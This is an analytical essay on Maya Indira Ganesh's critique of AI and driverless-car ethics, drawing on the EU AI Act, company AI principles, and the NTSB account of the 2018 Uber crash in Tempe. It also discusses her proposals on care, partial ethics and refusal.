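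A company can give a board more power than this. Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, makes binding decisions on whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. The board mostly deals with speech rather than AI, but its design addresses part of Ganesh's objection, since Meta can't simply overrule a decision about a post. Meta can still reject the board's advice on general policy, so the design leaves open the question of who should decide those larger policies.

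### From principles to law

The European Union provides evidence against treating principles as a substitute for law. In April 2019, a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The guidelines listed seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, good data governance and transparency, but nobody was legally required to follow them.

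Five years later the EU adopted the AI Act. Its preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines and lists their seven principles, several of which became legal duties. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, must design it so that a person can oversee it effectively. The Act also draws on the EU's older product safety rules, so some of these duties might have existed without the guidelines. But the guidelines were more useful than Munn suggests when he calls principles meaningless, because they gave lawmakers, companies and campaigners a shared vocabulary before anyone had drafted the law.

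The same history also supports Ganesh's critique. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, complained in 2019 that industry had too much influence on it. He had worked on a list of uses that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. The final guidelines replaced these "red lines" with milder "critical concerns", and Metzinger called the result ethics washing. Elected politicians later restored part of the list, prohibiting something that the expert group, with its many industry members, had been unwilling to prohibit. The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but it exempts military systems.

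In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) warned against what she called "ethics bashing", the dismissal of ethics altogether because companies misuse it. She thought people who do this confuse moral philosophy with ethics boards and corporate codes, and treat it as a rival to political action. But philosophy can also help people ask whether a company should regulate itself at all. By 2022, this dismissal seemed widespread to Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues. In *Economies of Virtue*, they expected many people working for social justice to answer "nothing at all" if asked what AI ethics does.

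Ganesh comes close to ethics bashing when she and Nyrup reduce the field to business ethics, especially since they were teaching it to people who wanted to do it well. She is more careful elsewhere, telling Muravyov that the word "ethics" still has power because nobody wants to be called unethical, though she would prefer to discuss values without the label. Her objection is strongest against companies that judge themselves, and Bietti would have little reason to disagree.

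### When companies withdraw their promises

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after the staff protests over drone footage. The principles included a promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed this promise in February 2025. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Even if that reasoning is sound, the original promise was weak because Google could cancel it without anyone else's consent.

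Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a more demanding kind of commitment in 2023, when it promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The company argued that if it stopped while its competitors continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also said that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals.

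The decision supports Ganesh's remark that companies discard ethics when it is inconvenient, though "theater" is too strong a word for this case, because the policy had affected Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025, for instance, the company released a model with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's explanation in 2026 is also a good argument for outside rules. If a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, even a sincere company will struggle to keep a promise to stop, and only a rule that also binds its competitors would remove the problem.

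California has gone some way towards such a rule. Since January 2026, a state law has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Several companies already had such frameworks, so here too voluntary ethics influenced the law. But each developer still writes its own framework and may weaken it if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

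## What she proposes instead

Ganesh wants laws that bind the people and institutions building AI, but most of her proposals concern the earlier step of deciding where to look for ethical questions. She starts from the work of Mike Ananny, a scholar of communication and technology, who defines technology ethics as a mix of formal codes, professional cultures, technical capabilities, social practices and individual decisions. Ganesh infers that ethics arises from particular situations, so a rule programmed into a car can only be one part of it.

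### The Imagining Ethics workshop

In April 2017 Ganesh tried out this idea in a workshop called Imagining Ethics at New Inc, an incubator for art and technology in New York. She described it in an essay for The Society Pages. A group spent just over two hours on three scenarios set five years in the future. One task was to write a quick-start guide for the new owner of a driverless car. Another was to script a conversation in which a 13-year-old asks her parents to let her hire a driverless car to see a film with friends, without an adult. The third was to plot a film about two security guards who lose a driverless truck from their garage and eventually find it.

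The method comes from design fiction, in which people invent objects or stories from a possible near future and use them to discuss what living in it would be like. Ganesh set very few rules, and she wanted to draw out the participants' hopes, worries and questions rather than accurate predictions. Unlike the Moral Machine's dilemmas, the cinema scenario doesn't involve an imminent death, but the family still has to decide how far to trust the child, the car and the company that runs it. Some families now face this decision, because Waymo has let teenagers aged 14 and over ride alone in Phoenix since 2025.

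Ganesh's essay explains how the workshop was set up but does not report the guides, dialogue or plots that the group produced, so it gives no evidence that the workshop changed anyone's mind or uncovered a problem that specialists had missed. A small group at an art incubator also cannot show what a city's residents want. The questions Ganesh raises in the essay support the approach better. She asks, for example, who is responsible if a car's mapping system avoids "high crime neighbourhoods" and so denies a whole community the service. This question would never come up in a trolley case, because it does not involve a crash. A city could also act on it, for instance by requiring taxi companies to serve every district.

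### Accountability after the Arizona crash

Ganesh writes in her thesis that "ethics is really about industrial accountability". She wants responsibility to extend across carmakers, software companies, their suppliers and the governments that let them test on public roads. Her main case study is the Uber crash in Tempe.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 45 mph when its sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her first as a vehicle and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her without braking harder than its specifications allowed. Uber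 had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking would only soften the crash, and relied on the human operator to step in. It had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it.

Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two operators to one, as Fortune (2019) reported, and its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. A camera filmed the operators, but the company rarely checked whether they were following its procedures. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's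 weak oversight of testing as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

A prosecutor from another Arizona county handled the case because of a potential conflict of interest, according to WAMC (2019), and cleared Uber of criminal liability. She then returned the case to Phoenix-area prosecutors so they could decide whether to charge the driver, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. They charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020.

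She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as reported in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching television. They said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. One lawyer also argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car.

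Ganesh described this pattern to The Good Robot with a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish, the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame. Ganesh said she does not oppose driverless cars, but objects to fixing accountability on the moment of the crash, because the whole system, including its data sets and poorly paid image labellers, helped cause it.

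The criminal case supports her, but Uber did not escape all consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family and withdrew more than ninety test cars from Arizona's roads, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. The governor banned it from resuming tests there. Afterwards Uber put a second operator back in its test cars, monitored the operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. These changes suggest Uber could have made the tests safer before the crash. Vasquez still had a duty to watch the road, however badly Uber supervised her.

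In the thesis, Ganesh asks for stricter rules on public testing, and for new insurance and social protections for test drivers and for owners who have limited ability to intervene. She also wants carmakers to take responsibility for how their computer-vision suppliers build and test their products. She gives regulators little detail, but the NTSB made similar demands in a form they can apply. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts assess the plan before issuing a permit.

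Driverless taxis have since changed the problem, because they have no operator behind the wheel to blame. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reported that data continue to show that robotaxis are safer than human drivers, with the widest gap in Phoenix, the metropolitan area that includes Tempe. A lower crash rate should count heavily in any ethics that puts people first, but it does not settle who is accountable for the remaining crashes, though the company is now the obvious candidate. Elish's term still fits test cars and partly automated cars, whose drivers must take over at short notice.

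### Care and collective practice

Ganesh takes the idea of an ethics of care from Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology. By her account, it puts people first and is concerned with what duties others have towards them. Asaro contrasts it with "models of threat", which reduce people to statistics and treat everyone on a list as a danger, including likely victims. Ganesh presents this as a lesson from the debate on autonomous weapons, although the article she cites is about predictive policing. Suppose police software lists people likely to be involved in a shooting. Under a model of threat, officers would watch them, whereas under an ethics of care the city would look for ways to keep each of them safe, such as a job or a move to another district.

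Ganesh asks why care doesn't shape city transport in the same way. A sceptic could answer that care, like justice, is a general principle, so she is replacing one short list of values with another. She doesn't address this objection directly. In her defence, care directs attention to particular people and their needs, which a company cannot meet by publishing a definition. But the principle of care doesn't determine whose need comes first if bus passengers want a fast lane along a kerb where disabled residents need to park. Ganesh told Aleya that she thinks of ethics as "a social negotiation of human values", which suggests that residents should work it out together. She doesn't explain who should take part or what should happen if they can't agree.

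She is more practical about work inside organisations. Her example is the "Stochastic Parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which criticised large language models for their environmental costs and for perpetuating dominant views of the world. Ganesh highlights its recommendations that developers document how they choose their data, assess a product's later effects and ask whether it benefits already marginalised communities. The paper also recommends a "pre-mortem", a meeting before release at which a team imagines that the product has failed and works out why.

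Ganesh likes that this makes ethics a collective process, whereas a training course leaves it to individuals. But she notes that the recommendations work within a company rather than through outside law, which is awkward for a critic of self-regulation. Gebru's case shows the difficulty. Ganesh writes that Google fired Gebru because of her work on the paper, while Google maintained that she had resigned. On either account, a team that wants to question its employer's business needs some protection from that employer. Ganesh mentions organising by gig workers and Silicon Valley staff but does not develop it into a proposal.

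### Partial ethics

Ganesh draws her next proposal from the political geographer Louise Amoore, who argues that algorithms capture the world only in part. A machine-learning system compresses its input, looks for correlations and makes predictions. Ganesh reasons that any values programmed into such a system will lose some of their complexity in the same process. She thinks people should acknowledge what these systems leave out and limit what they let the systems do accordingly, rather than reject them.

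A driverless car, for example, depends on a map that takes time to update. Its sensors have to detect a change in the street and send the data to a remote server, which sends a new map to the car and others in the fleet. Until then, the car relies on an outdated map. Predictive policing software has a more serious gap between its data and reality, because its crime data come largely from neighbourhoods that the police already watch closely. If officers treat its output as a fact about a person, they could wrongly arrest someone.

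Engineers' software already assigns probabilities to what it detects, but a probability only helps if someone decides what the machine should do when it is low. Uber's software changed its classification of Herzberg without slowing the car in response to her. Engineers could apply Ganesh's advice by making a car slow down whenever its software cannot settle on a classification of what is ahead. She does not propose this rule herself, and her advice is far from a safety standard, but an engineer could derive one from it.

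### Refusal

Refusal means rejecting a technology's terms instead of asking for a better version. Ganesh takes the idea from Ramon Amaro, a philosopher of technology who writes about Black life and computing. After *Gender Shades*, companies promised to recognise darker faces more accurately. Amaro asks instead how Black people might gain a right to refuse such representation. As Ganesh explains, this means that being legible to a machine should not be the starting point for ethics or for changing people's lives. It need not mean going off the grid.

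In their paper, Ganesh and Moss separate refusal from resistance. They describe a dominant kind of resistance that "filters up" to large technology companies, which turn it into design fixes. Other resistance comes from advocates and scholars who draw on people's lived experience of algorithms. They see refusal as building on feminist organising, decolonial thought and a new Luddism, and as encouraging people to rethink what place, if any, technology should have in their lives. Wright quotes small examples from the paper, such as keeping private matters offline or using an anonymous account to talk to a few confidants. Wright adds the condition that people must be able to refuse and still hold a place in society.

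Many people cannot leave digital systems. Ganesh called a clean exit a fantasy and told Aleya that some delivery workers have no "outside" to go to, because an app controls their work. Her research with queer activists in Nairobi about a decade earlier describes something between leaving these systems and accepting them. The activists shared personal information online a little at a time, to build trust before they met anyone in person. They could choose who saw them, but they still risked blackmail and entrapment.

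Groups can sometimes refuse more than individuals can. In 2020 a sister company of Google abandoned a plan to build a "smart" district on Toronto's waterfront. Ganesh credits organised public resistance, while the company blamed economic uncertainty. Refusing a moving car is much harder, because even a pedestrian who objects to the car needs it to detect her. Ganesh accepts that people can be harmed whether or not a machine recognises them, but she does not say how they should choose between the two risks.

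By 2025 she was more guarded about both ideas. She told Muravyov that companies co-opt resistance easily and now use activists' language, and that refusal "isn't a blueprint". Other writers have tried to add a constructive element. OsloMet's *Towards Algorithmic Luddism* (2025) summarises a framework by Vassilis Charitsis, Mikko Laamanen and Tuukka Lehtiniemi that combines refusal and resistance with "reimagining" and does not reject technology altogether.

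### Starting from the street

At the end of the thesis, Ganesh suggests that an ethics of driving could start from the journeys people need to make and the requirements of disabled and marginalised people, as well as from urban space and energy use. An ethics would then follow from the politics of bringing complex machines into places where people live.

The road in Tempe shows how this changes the questions. According to the NTSB, a decorative brick feature that looked like a path crossed the wide median near the crash site, although signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing there. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet away in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other. After Herzberg's death, the city added more signs and replaced the bricks with rocks. Someone who starts with the street rather than the car asks why people walk there and whether they need a crossing or slower traffic, as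 well as why the software failed to classify her. Either change would help pedestrians whether a person or software was driving.

These starting points can conflict, and Ganesh does not rank them, so a planner would still have to choose between them. For example, a driverless taxi could give a blind person a door-to-door journey that no bus provides, but a large fleet might use more energy than buses. Ganesh has begun to ask the public, though. She told Aleya that *AI in the Street*, a report she co-wrote, found that people felt watched by things like billboards with cameras and had no way to look back. A planner could conclude that residents want a say before a company installs such equipment.

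### From ethics to values

Ganesh hoped to reframe ethics in 2017 and still wanted to reconceptualise it in her 2021 thesis, but in 2025 she suggested dropping the word. "So maybe we shouldn't even call it 'ethics' anymore," she told Muravyov, and suggested asking which values drive society, such as efficiency, profit or innovation. She said Elon Musk and the conservative activist Christopher Rufo have clear ideas of the world they want, and that their opponents need to argue about values and power just as openly. When Muravyov asked whether machine ethics could serve a purpose under another name, she said it could.

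Her position changed less than this suggests, since she already put politics before ethics in her thesis and still used the word "ethics" in her later conversation with Aleya. A new label offers little protection, because engineers already call some of their work "value alignment" and companies publish lists of values as readily as lists of principles. People who argue openly about efficiency and fairness will still need reasons for preferring one to the other, and moral philosophers have long studied such reasons.

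Muravyov, who teaches technology ethics to engineers, raised a different objection. He granted that students will need a job and a salary, and that unions may solve many problems better than ethics courses do. But he argued that a person's decisions still matter ethically even when society constrains them. Ganesh replied that there is "no substitute for personal reckoning". She then described the anthropologist Nick Seaver's research on engineers who took pride in "caring" music recommendations. As their start-ups grew and came to rely on cruder metrics, the engineers began to see some more manageable part of their work as the ethical part.

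Ganesh concedes Muravyov's point in her reply, and Ananny's definition already included individual decisions. But Seaver's example shows how engineers live with a compromise but not when they should refuse one. Ganesh gives no guidance to an engineer who must decide whether to approve a test car with one operator instead of two.

She offers irony as a way to live with such tensions. Critics of technology often try to expose what a company is hiding, and Muravyov has found that computer science students can feel that this exposure takes the joy out of their work. He thinks irony might make them smile first and then wonder whether everything needs automating. Ganesh calls irony "an opportunity for ambivalence", by which she means staying engaged with digital technology without being fully reconciled to it. Some of her friends and colleagues tell her she isn't hard enough on the industry. She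 answers that computing is fun for many people and creates beautiful things. In 2021 she told The Good Robot that people do not ask often enough what joy or abundance a technology offers.

Ambivalence may suit a classroom better than a licensing office, where an official eventually has to approve or reject a vehicle. Ganesh told Muravyov about a disabled colleague who did not want her technology to work too smoothly, because breakdowns let people see who is being left out. That is a good reason to distrust a seamless app, but an official could hardly use it to justify approving a car with unreliable brakes.
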